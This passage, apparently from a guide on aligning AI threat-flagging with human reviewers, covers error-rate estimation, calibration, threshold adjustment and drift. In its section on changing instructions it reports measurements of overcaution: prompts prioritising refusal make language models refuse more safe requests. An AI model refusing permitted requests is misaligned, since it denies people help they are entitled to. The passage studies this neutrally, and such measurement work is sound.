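share of threats = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

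In the example, H is about 65% and F about 0.2%. If the AI flags 300 of 10,000 messages the next week, the correction gives (3% − 0.2%) / (65% − 0.2%), or about 430 threats. But the correction is valid only if H and F haven't changed, and the overseer needs another audit to check that.

### Estimating error rates from disagreements

The audit treats the reviewers' judgments as the standard. Doctors often have no definitive way to confirm a disease either, or they use one only on some patients. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, describes how they usually confirm a disease only in people who have tested positive. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to estimate the error rates of every test or reviewer using only the pattern of their disagreements.

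The best-known comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with errors in patient records. It works in a loop, which *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains in words:

1. Guess the right answer for each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common threats are and how often each judge is right about threats and about harmless messages.
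3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a threat. Reliable judges now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a case is a threat is

q = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

where π is the share of threats among all cases. A is the chance of getting exactly this set of answers about a threat, and B is the chance of getting it about a harmless message. To find A, multiply together H for each judge who flagged the case and 1 − H for each judge who didn't. B uses F in the same way.

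Suppose two reviewers and an AI system judge 10,000 messages from a difficult queue. In this invented queue, 20% of the messages are threats and the three make their mistakes independently. The method gets only their answers:

| Judge | Hit rate, first round | Hit rate, final | False alarms, first round | False alarms, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 89% | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Reviewer B | 83% | 80% | 8% | 10% |
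| AI system | 70% | 60% | 17% | 20% |

The first round overestimates the AI's reliability because the majority vote includes the AI's own vote. Further rounds correct this, and the final figures are the true ones. The method also overturns some of the majority's decisions. Reviewer B and the AI flagged 240 messages that Reviewer A cleared. The majority vote counts them all as threats, but the probability that each is a threat drops to 59% after the first round and 40% by the end, because Reviewer A is the most reliable of the three.

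The result depends on how the method is implemented. The version for yes-or-no answers in *SkillAggregation* (2024) leaves out π, which amounts to assuming that half of all cases are threats. With the same error rates, the 40% would become 73%, and the error would be worse in a queue where threats were rarer. The loop also often ends with error rates of exactly 0 or 1. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* finds examples in Dawid and Skene's original paper and calls such values implausible.

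With only two judges, one set of messages isn't enough to estimate their error rates. Each message falls into one of four groups (both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does), but because the four counts add up to a known total, they give only three independent figures. Three figures can't determine five unknowns, which are the two hit rates, the two false-alarm rates and the share of threats. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. The second population adds three figures and only one unknown, its own rate of disease, which makes six of each.

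For example, a reviewer and an AI system might both judge 1,000 messages that users reported and 1,000 that a keyword filter picked out. These counts are invented:

| Source | Both flag | Reviewer only | AI only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | 375 | 75 | 225 | 325 |
| Keyword filter | 99 | 71 | 261 | 569 |

Among the user reports, the reviewer flags 45% and the AI flags 60%. If their flags were unrelated, they would flag 27% of the messages in common, but they flag 37.5% in common, an excess of 0.105. In the keyword queue, the excess is 0.0378. When the judges make mistakes independently, the excess equals p(1 − p)(H₁ − F₁)(H₂ − F₂), where p is the share of threats in the queue.

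Between the first queue and the second, the reviewer's flag rate falls by 0.28 and the AI's by 0.24. These falls equal (p₁ − p₂)(H₁ − F₁) and (p₁ − p₂)(H₂ − F₂). Dividing each excess by the product of the two falls, 0.0672, cancels the judges' error rates:

p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 1.5625

p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 0.5625

The solution is that threats make up 50% of the user reports and 10% of the keyword queue. The reviewer then flags 80% of threats and 10% of harmless messages, and the AI flags 90% of threats and 30% of harmless messages. Threat shares of 50% and 90% also fit, but only if the reviewer and the AI both flag harmless messages more often than threats, so we can rule them out.

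*Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives Hui and Walter's general condition for estimating judges' error rates without known right answers. With R judges, the number of populations must be at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1), so two judges need two populations and three judges need one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless applied Dawid and Skene's method to just two language models, which classified comments in software code. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and assumed that the models were more often right than wrong. The models' answers alone can't determine their error rates, so the estimates must depend heavily on those labels and that assumption.

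Real counts also vary by chance, and the method needs many samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle and found that measuring a hit rate of 70% to within 5 percentage points would take about 50,000 samples.

### Mistakes that judges share

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains that Hui and Walter's method requires each test to work equally well in both populations. A blood test may meet this requirement, but a reviewer who knows that a user reported a message may need less evidence to flag it, so hiding the source of each message would help.

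Independence is harder to secure. Two judges are independent in the required sense if, once we know whether a message is a threat, knowing one judge's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* defines independence this way for tests on animals. People and AI systems often don't meet this condition, because both find veiled threats hard to judge.

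Suppose a fifth of all threats are so veiled that neither the reviewers nor the AI can tell them from harmless messages. The reviewers and the AI each flag 95% of the other threats and 10% of everything else, including the veiled threats. Their true hit rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%, or 78%. But Hui and Walter's method will give an estimate of 95%, because it will count the veiled threats as harmless. The counts fit this wrong answer perfectly, so the overseer can't detect the error from them. If the threats that everyone misses have something in common, such as a dialect that none of the judges speak, the overseer won't be able to see that from the estimates either.

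Copies of a judge distort the estimates even more. If a company replaces Reviewer B with a second copy of the AI that always gives the same answer, Dawid and Skene's method can fit all the answers by treating the AI's flags as the truth. It will then estimate that the AI has a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms, and count every disagreement as the remaining reviewer's mistake. Two models with overlapping training data cause a milder version of the same problem. An estimated error rate of exactly zero should make an overseer suspect that two judges aren't independent.

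Statisticians have extended these models to allow for shared errors, but the overseer then has to choose how to model the sharing, and *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model chosen. Finding judges who go wrong for different reasons is probably better. Cong and colleagues found that people and language models had trouble with largely different summaries, which suggests that a person and a language model make a more useful pair than two language models. Someone with information that neither of them has, such as a later police report, would be better still.

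### Telling skill from threshold with partial outcomes

Later events sometimes reveal missed cases, but not false alarms. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray will probably never learn whether she was right, since the patient gets antibiotics and recovers either way. But if she misses a case, the patient gets worse and comes back. Similarly, when a flagged attack doesn't happen, overseers may not know whether the flag prevented it or was a false alarm.

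Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this one-sided evidence to separate radiologists' skill from their thresholds. They analysed 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist had a similar mix of patients. They recorded how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia, and what share of that radiologist's patients went home without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days.

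Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer. Diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th, and miss rates from 0.2% to 1.8%.

An invented example shows why this must involve skill. Radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 12% of her patients and misses it in another 1.5%, while Radiologist B diagnoses it in 9% and misses it in 0.5%. Because their patients are alike, the same share S has pneumonia in both groups. A correctly diagnoses S − 1.5% and B correctly diagnoses S − 0.5%, so A finds fewer of the sick patients. A's false alarms are 12% − (S − 1.5%) and B's are 9% − (S − 0.5%), so A's are 4 percentage points higher whatever S is. A does worse on both counts, and a difference in threshold alone can't explain that. The same reasoning applies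 if A diagnoses fewer patients than B, as long as A's extra misses outnumber B's extra diagnoses.

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of disease and sets a threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in misses. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a missed case was 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists also chose lower thresholds, which makes sense if they know they might overlook a serious illness.

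If an organisation forces a less skilled radiologist to diagnose pneumonia as rarely as her more skilled colleagues do, she will miss even more cases. Chan and colleagues found that making everyone diagnose at the same rate could do harm overall, whereas improving skill could bring much larger gains. An overseer who notices that an AI system flags twice as much as the reviewers should therefore check how well it distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones before raising its threshold. She can borrow the study's design by assigning messages at random to the AI or the reviewers and having a separate panel audit a sample of what each cleared. The panel's opinion is weaker evidence of a missed case than a patient's return with pneumonia, and even returns undercount missed cases because some patients recover at home or go to another hospital.

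### When more than one answer is reasonable

All of these methods assume that each case has one right answer. This assumption fails under rating indeterminacy, when more than one answer is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* traces this indeterminacy to instructions that leave out context and to poorly defined concepts.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how making reviewers choose a single answer can lead an organisation to pick the wrong AI judge. Suppose that 70 of 100 messages have only one reasonable answer and the other 30 could go either way. When reviewers have to choose, they flag none of the 30. AI system A gets the 70 right but flags the 30, so it agrees with the reviewers 70% of the time. AI system B flags none of the 30 but gets 20 of the 70 wrong, so it agrees 80%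 of the time. The organisation picks B, even though only B gave unreasonable answers.

Their remedy is to ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable. Each message's score is the share of raters who would accept "threat", and the organisation calculates the average squared difference between these scores and the AI's equivalent scores. This comparison doesn't need a single right answer for each message.

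Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected, though the typical loss was smaller. In simulations, how people and models resolved a forced choice sometimes mattered more than rating errors, even when raters made errors 30% of the time. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped most. Decisions based on a single rating disagreed with those of the full rater population on 30% of items.

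Collecting more forced choices won't solve the problem, because Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying sets of reasonable answers only if the options leave no such overlap. In one case study, they used existing ratings of online comments, which didn't show how many people who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried different assumptions. If none would have, decisions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 about which comments to suppress matched people's 61% of the time, and those of Mistral Small 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet's decisions matched 42% of the time and Mistral Small's 100%. Someone choosing the model that most often matched the majority answer would have picked Sonnet under both assumptions.

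Mistral Small may be a poor judge despite the 100% agreement. Perfect agreement on contested comments is unlikely unless each side gives almost every comment the same label. The simplest explanation is that Mistral Small called almost everything toxic, and the 40% assumption made almost everything count as toxic for people too.

Organisations that use response sets still need a threshold. In the invented example, system A made no unreasonable decisions, but it would still send reviewers 30 messages they would rather not see. An organisation could sensibly collect response sets for a few hundred messages to find out how many have two reasonable answers, then decide how both people and the AI should handle those.

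### Rewarding reports that nobody can check

Estimates from disagreement depend on reviewers answering carefully and honestly. A reviewer who knows nobody can check her work may skim, or give the answer she expects to cause the least trouble. Paying reviewers for agreeing with a colleague makes the second habit worse. A reviewer who thinks a veiled message is a threat but expects her colleagues to clear it earns more by clearing it too.

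Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to make honest reports earn the most by comparing reviewers' reports with each other. One simple version pays two reviewers when they agree on the same message and deducts the same amount when one reviewer's answer to a message matches the other's answer to an unrelated message. Their average reward is p_o − p_e, the rate of agreement on the same message minus the rate on unrelated ones, which is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Two reviewers who clear everything earn nothing because both rates are 100%.

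Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) works even if each person answers only one question. Everyone gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The scheme then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Writing x_k for the actual share who gave answer k, and y_k for the average prediction (a geometric mean), a person who answers k earns

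log(x_k / y_k)

plus a second score, which is highest when their own predictions match the actual shares.

Suppose 30% of reviewers call a message a threat, but all of them predicted that only 15% would. With logarithms to base 2, those who answered "threat" score log₂(0.30/0.15) = +1, and those who answered "not a threat" score log₂(0.70/0.85) = −0.28. The minority scores higher, so a reviewer has no reason to hide a view just because it is unpopular. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Reviewers who see a threat will expect that answer to be more common than other reviewers do, so they will expect the average prediction to be too low. Prelec proved that answering honestly is then the best strategy if everyone else is honest, there are many respondents, and they all start from the same background beliefs.

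But reviewers could also agree to answer "not a threat" every time and predict that everyone else will, which makes both scores zero. If the scheme weights the two scores equally, the group's rewards always add up to zero, so a group that reads the messages and answers honestly earns no more on average. The simple version of peer prediction has a similar weakness. If half of all messages contain the word "kill", reviewers who flag exactly those messages earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the highest average possible, without thinking about threats.

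Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is unavoidable when reviewers can coordinate on something easy to observe. They found it works better to have a trusted evaluator check a few answers at random, and to pay reviewers according to those checks and a flat rate otherwise. For harm flagging, this means paying reviewers for agreeing with the policy owner on a small random sample. This gives them a reason to read carefully, but also rewards them for guessing what the policy owner thinks.

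Researchers have begun to train language models with peer prediction, using the reward as a training signal. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored a model's answers by how much they helped a second model predict a third model's answers. Retraining with this score restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost in earlier training, even when the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. This is encouraging for questions whose answers a small model can't check. But researchers can look up the answer to a factual question afterwards, which they can't do for a borderline threat. Models could also predict each other very well because they share a habit, such as treating any mention of a weapon as a threat.

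### Does agreement find a line or create one?

If the reviewers and the AI system eventually flag the same messages, one view is that they have found where credible threats begin. When people who have never met start flagging at about the same point, something outside them presumably explains it, just as pneumonia explains why two radiologists see the same shadow. Dawid and Skene's method likewise assumes that every case has a true label and uses that label to explain why judges agree. The epistemic theory of vagueness also fits this view, because it holds that vague terms have sharp boundaries even though we can't know where they are.

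The other view is that agreement creates the line. Dawid and Skene's method would produce "true labels" even for a question with no true answer, such as whether a cloud is friendly. Reviewers who have read the same definition and precedents agree largely because they were taught to, and a different policy owner could have taught them something else. On this view, the line is like the voting age. People had good reasons to set that age near 18, but it had no exact value until they chose one.

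An organisation could gather some evidence on whether reviewers discover a threshold or create one by dividing them at random into two groups and letting each discuss cases until its members agree. If one group ends up flagging from 40 on the severity scale and the other from 60, each has created its own threshold. If both end up near 50, that is some evidence of discovery, but they may only have started with the same assumptions, which could be mistaken. Repeating the exercise with people from another country, or with people who have received threats, would be a harder test.

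The two views probably apply to different cases. A message that names a man, his address, Friday at six and the knife is a threat even if a group of reviewers agrees to clear it. For messages in the middle of the series, it is hard to say what the group could be wrong about once it knows all the facts. When a single reviewer dissents in a clear case, the overseer should look at the evidence again, because the dissenter may have noticed something that everyone else missed. In a borderline case, the dissenter is proposing a different line, and the overseer should ask whom that line would protect and whom it would burden.

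## Adjusting thresholds to match and keeping them matched

When reviewers and an AI system draw the line in different places, adjusting the AI to match the reviewers may be a mistake, although most organisations will want to do so because changing a setting is quicker than retraining people. In the invented comparison used to introduce signal detection, the reviewers flagged 80% of credible threats and 10% of harmless messages, while the AI flagged 95% and 32%. Suppose 1,000 messages include 100 threats. Raising the AI's threshold to match the reviewers' would make it flag 198 fewer harmless messages but miss 15 more threats.

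### Deciding which side should move

The policy owner must decide whether finding one more threat is worth reading 13 harmless messages. If it is, the reviewers should lower their threshold and the AI should keep its own. Before deciding, the owner can benefit from ruling on a sample of the messages that one side flags and the other clears, without knowing which side flagged which. The rulings may show that the reviewers never absorbed a recent change to the definition, or that a dread of police visits is affecting their labels. If each side misses threats about as often as it flags harmless messages, the problem is how well they can tell the two apart, and moving a threshold won't fix it. If the owner dislikes both sides' decisions, the written rule probably needs revising.

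Sometimes the two thresholds don't need to match. An AI system that only passes messages to a reviewer can reasonably flag more than the reviewer will uphold. A less skilled judge may also need a lower threshold, as Chan and colleagues found with radiologists, so an organisation should compare the judges' skill (d′) before it compares their thresholds.

### Finding the panel's line by halving

Suppose the policy owner decides that the AI should move to where a reference panel, the people whose judgments the organisation has chosen to count, draws the line. The AI gives each message a severity score from 0 to 100, and the organisation wants to know the score at which half of the panel would flag a message. Testing every score would take a great many rulings. It is quicker to test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the line, and repeat. In this invented search, ten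 people rule on ten messages in each batch:

| Batch | AI's score | Share of rulings that say "threat" | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50 | 15% | 50 to 100 |
| 2 | about 75 | 80% | 50 to 75 |
| 3 | about 62 | 45% | 62 to 75 |
| 4 | about 69 | 65% | 62 to 69 |

Four batches shrink the range from 100 points to 7. Three more would bring it below one point, but the panel is almost evenly split by then, so chance would decide which half to discard. The search never returns to a range it has discarded, so an early mistake is permanent unless the panel also reviews a few messages from those ranges. Reviewing them also tests the assumption that the panel flags more often as the AI's score rises. If messages scored 20 get more flags than messages scored 50, no cut-off on that score will work well.

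Each person should rule without seeing the AI's score or anyone else's answer. The organisation should also mix in some clear cases, since a long run of borderline messages could shift the panel's standard.

Once the search has found the right region, the organisation collects rulings on a larger set of messages, perhaps 300 with scores between 40 and 90, and fits a curve to 200 of them. A curve that fits the batches above is

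share of panel flagging = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 64)/8))

where s is the AI's score. The 64 is the score at which the panel splits evenly, and the 8 controls how gradually its opinion changes. The other 100 messages test the curve. It predicts that 65% of the panel will flag messages that score 69, and the held-out rulings should come out close to that. It is worth checking different kinds of message separately, since a model's severity can vary with the target.

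### What a calibrated score means

With this curve, the AI can report "65%" instead of "69", meaning that it predicts about 65% of the panel would flag a message like this one. Scores are calibrated in this sense if the panel flags messages as often as the scores predict. For a vague category, this is more useful than a degree of truth because an organisation can check it by asking the panel. The percentage isn't the chance that the writer will attack anyone, and it doesn't show that the panel is right. An organisation that uses a different panel would need to fit a new curve.

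Calibration also doesn't make a score informative. If the panel flags 5% of all messages, an AI that gives every message a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling messages apart. Someone still has to choose a cut-off. The cut-off is 64 on the original scale if the AI should flag messages that a majority of the panel would flag, and 57 if it should flag messages that at least 30% would flag.

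In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged whether each post used it in a derogatory way or in a reclaimed one, to express pride or camaraderie. Chance and Chang plotted the share who answered "derogatory" against the hate and harassment scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. Many posts that the community considered reclaimed had high scores, and many derogatory posts scored near zero for hate. Chance and Chang point out that the tool isn't designed to predict whether a slur is derogatory. But a company couldn't match the community's judgment by moving a cut-off, because lowering it would flag more reclaimed posts and raising it would miss more derogatory ones.

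They also point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose the score at which its tool reports a violation, although it publishes the tool's categories and the tool returns a score for each. A company using the tool's verdicts therefore knows what "harassment" covers but not how much evidence it takes for the tool to flag it. The company can use the scores to set its own cut-off, as above, but it would need to repeat the work whenever the model changes. The version that Chance and Chang tested is labelled "latest", which may not always refer to the same model.

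### Ways to move an AI system's line

#### Changing the cut-off

If an AI system gives a usable score, the simplest method is to raise or lower its cut-off. This doesn't change how messages are ranked, and anyone can reverse it. In the running example, the AI's criterion has to rise from −0.59 to +0.22 while d′ stays at 2.11. Then z(H) is 2.11/2 − 0.22 = 0.84 and z(F) is −2.11/2 − 0.22 = −1.28, which gives a hit rate of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

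The AI and the reviewers would now each flag 170 of the 1,000 messages, 80 of them threats and 90 harmless. But if they make their mistakes independently, only 73 messages would be flagged by both, 64 of them threats and 9 harmless. Each would flag another 97 that the other would clear. An AI that flagged 170 messages at random would also match the reviewers' flag rate, so an organisation that reports equal flag rates as proof of alignment should report the overlap too.

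#### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration changes what each score means, so an existing cut-off gives different decisions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested recalibration on 977 human-marked practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam. Twelve language models marked the essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All the models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but one model's marks were 30 points higher than the human marks on average, and another's were 189 points lower.

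Correcting each model's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human marks, cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays cut it to 167. Fitting a straight line did slightly better, at 154. A more flexible method did worse, at 178, because it also fitted the quirks of the 100 essays.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though their human marks were high enough to pass. The correction reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% whose human marks were too low, so it still disagreed with the human marks on 26% of the essays. Some of those disagreements may be due to errors in the human marks, which came from websites where students submit practice essays.

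A single correction also can't fix a model that is too generous at one end of the scale and too harsh at the other. On average, the models marked the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Mistakes in the human marks would produce a similar pattern, so Sunkavalli repeated the check on four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. An AI system that scores veiled threats too low and crude jokes too high would have the same problem and need a separate correction for each.

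#### Changing the instructions

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how instructions change a model's readiness to refuse requests. They wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's message, with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for when the model was unsure. They tested 13 models, most of them on 850 requests, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

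The models refused most readily when told to prioritise refusing, with an average c of 0.30, and least readily when told to prioritise answering, with 0.55. All 13 moved in that direction. At a d′ of 2.4, which is about average for the study, this difference raises the hit rate from 74% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse:

| Version of the prompt | c | d′ |
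|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a default for uncertain cases | 0.36 | 2.41 |

The differences in d′ were not statistically significant. The last row is the least surprising, because one of the defaults was an instruction to refuse when unsure. But the explicit prompts lowered c even without a default. So an organisation that clarifies its instructions to make an AI system more accurate may only make it stricter.

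These averages are small compared with the gap of 0.81 in the running example, and Laubrock moved the criterion by nearly that much just by swapping the order of two possible answers. Instructions are therefore a poor way to adjust the criterion precisely. The study also relied on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify responses, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels on only 69%. It tested the three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, on at most 30 requests each. Refusing a request also isn't the same as flagging it, although both depend on where a model sets the threshold for harm.

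In an example closer to flagging, Chance and Chang added a sentence to the hate speech policy of Google's guard model ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system they tested. The scores the model gave reclaimed posts fell by 0.13 on average, but its scores for derogatory posts also fell, by 0.06. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The averages alone don't prove this, since the gap between the two groups widened slightly. But the rise in F1 is weak evidence of improvement, because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that never flagged anything would have scored 0.74.

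Examples in the prompt can also move the line a long way, as they did for GPT-5.6 in Majumdar and colleagues' tests.

#### Changing the model

Researchers can also move the criterion inside the model. Dong and colleagues studied when models choose to use a tool, and gave every question an evidence score from −3 to +3 based on how much closer the tool would bring a situation to normal. The correct answer is "Yes" for any score above 0. They could therefore define a model's criterion as the score at which it answers "Yes" half the time, and compare it across models.

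The researchers first tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. On a separate test of 600 cases, half of which called for a tool, steering raised a Mistral model's tool use from 37% to 55% of cases. Its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by three percentage points. The method isn't dependable. Eleven of sixteen models moved significantly in the intended direction, but only four passed both checks that the specific pattern was responsible.

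Next, they trained four models to imitate their own steered versions, and separately trained the same models on correct answers. A criterion of 0 would be ideal:

| Model | Criterion: before | after imitation | after correct answers | Accuracy: before | after imitation | after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
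| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 | 59% | 62% | 79% |

Imitation moved the criterion without significantly changing how well the models told good uses of a tool from bad ones, though a meaningful change remains possible for two of the four. Qwen3-8B went from far too reluctant to use the tool to far too ready to use it. Training on correct answers improved both the criterion and the ability to distinguish good uses from bad, but the improved ability didn't carry over to other tests. Training an AI system on rulings about threats therefore may not make it better at judging harassment.

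The shift from imitation did carry over to six other tests, which isn't always welcome. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had flagged too little and usually fell where it had flagged too much. Much of the shift was a greater tendency to answer "Yes", so the model could miss more harm if a company later asked whether a message was harmless.

A few labelled examples were usually enough to choose the right adjustment, which makes the result useful to most organisations. Steering five models towards action on five tests lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. When the researchers used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one. Adding a constant to the model's score for the answer "Yes", chosen the same way, worked as well in 19 of the 20 combinations where they could try it. Adding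 a constant is equivalent to moving a cut-off, so an organisation with access to the scores has little reason to retrain a model just to move its threshold, and should save training for a model with a low d′.

### Moving the reviewers' line

Reviewers have no cut-off to adjust, and telling them to "flag more" will probably produce more flags of every kind. Frame-of-reference training, which comes from research on how managers rate employees, tries to give everyone the same picture of what each rating means. For threats, it might go like this:

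1. The trainer goes through the definition and shows a clear threat, a clear non-threat and several borderline cases, explaining each ruling.
2. Reviewers judge a new set of messages alone.
3. The trainer reveals the agreed rulings and reasons. A reviewer who cleared the message about the employer who locks up learns which boundary note she missed.
4. Reviewers judge another set, and the trainer looks at whether their criteria have moved towards the rulings.

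Like the examples in an AI's prompt, the training messages shouldn't include reference cases.

Experiments on simple perception suggest that step 3 matters most. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. Without feedback, each person used their own definition of blue. When the researchers told them after every dot whether they were right, they drew the line in similar places. The feedback aligned their definitions of blue but hardly changed their ability to tell the colors apart.

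Joint review of cases suits questions that the agreed rulings don't settle. Reviewers judge the same messages alone, then meet to discuss those they disagree on, and the policy owner rules on any they can't resolve. They need to judge alone first because otherwise the most senior person may set the threshold, and the organisation won't know how far apart the others were. Reviewers should also judge some new messages alone after the meeting, because people can agree in a meeting and go back to their old habits the next day.

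### Why matched lines drift apart

#### Rare threats

People's idea of a harm can widen as the harm becomes rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots each and asked whether each dot was blue. Some students saw the share of dots from the blue half of the range fall from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw the same mix throughout didn't change how they judged the dots.

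The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. Judging by their statistical model, the money weakened the effect but the instruction alone did not. The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, 48 participants called more neutral faces threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A company that drives away people who make threats could therefore see little change in the number of flags from its reviewers.

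Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In searches for weapons in luggage and similar tasks, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. Lyu and colleagues traced the difference between the two effects to feedback. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback became more willing to say "blue", and people with feedback became less willing. One explanation is that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

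The widening may also be weaker in realistic work than with dots. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, feedback made both groups more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, but without feedback neither group's criterion moved significantly.

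Harm reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, which resembles the condition without feedback. The feedback they do get is lopsided, because users they wrongly ban can appeal while threats they miss usually stay hidden. This could make reviewers reluctant to flag. An organisation can't predict from these experiments which way its reviewers will drift, so it has to measure this. It should also include plenty of threats in training, because some of Lyu and colleagues' participants stayed reluctant to report targets in later rounds after practising with feedback while targets were rare.

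Adjusting the AI can cause the reviewers' threshold to drift. In the running example, threats make up 95 of the AI's 383 flags (25%) before the adjustment and 80 of 170 (47%) afterwards. Reviewers who read only flagged messages would suddenly see a much higher share of threats. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people became less willing to call a dot blue. So the reviewers' threshold might rise soon after the AI's was adjusted to match it, and an organisation that then adjusted the AI again would be matching it to a threshold that could still be changing.

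#### Standards that change during the work

Some changes in people's standards are improvements. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes how software developers who graded language model output kept revising their criteria, because looking at real output helped them work out what they wanted. The study calls this criteria drift and compares it to a teacher adjusting a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. A new model or prompt can restart the drift by producing unfamiliar output. It is unclear whether the criteria would have settled if the developers had graded for longer.

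A reviewer might decide after sixty messages that conditional threats ("if he comes back") deserve more attention than she has given them. She may be right, but her first sixty labels now follow a different standard from the rest. *Who Validates the Validators?* recommends that people reassess earlier grades after changing their criteria. The reviewer should also take the change to the policy owner, because otherwise her threshold will differ from her colleagues'.

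#### New model versions

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from the same company, and in every pair the two models differed in how harshly they marked essays. Marks fell by 133 points out of 1,000 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change was a fall of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in the middle of a year, its students would appear to get much worse at writing. Having each version mark 100 essays with known marks, then correcting for the difference, removed the false decline on average.

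All the models ran on one company's platform, so the platform, rather than the models, could have caused some of the changes. This hardly matters to a customer, who gets different scores either way. Keeping the old version isn't always possible, since one of the twelve models became unavailable during the study.

#### Reviewers who adopt the AI's verdict

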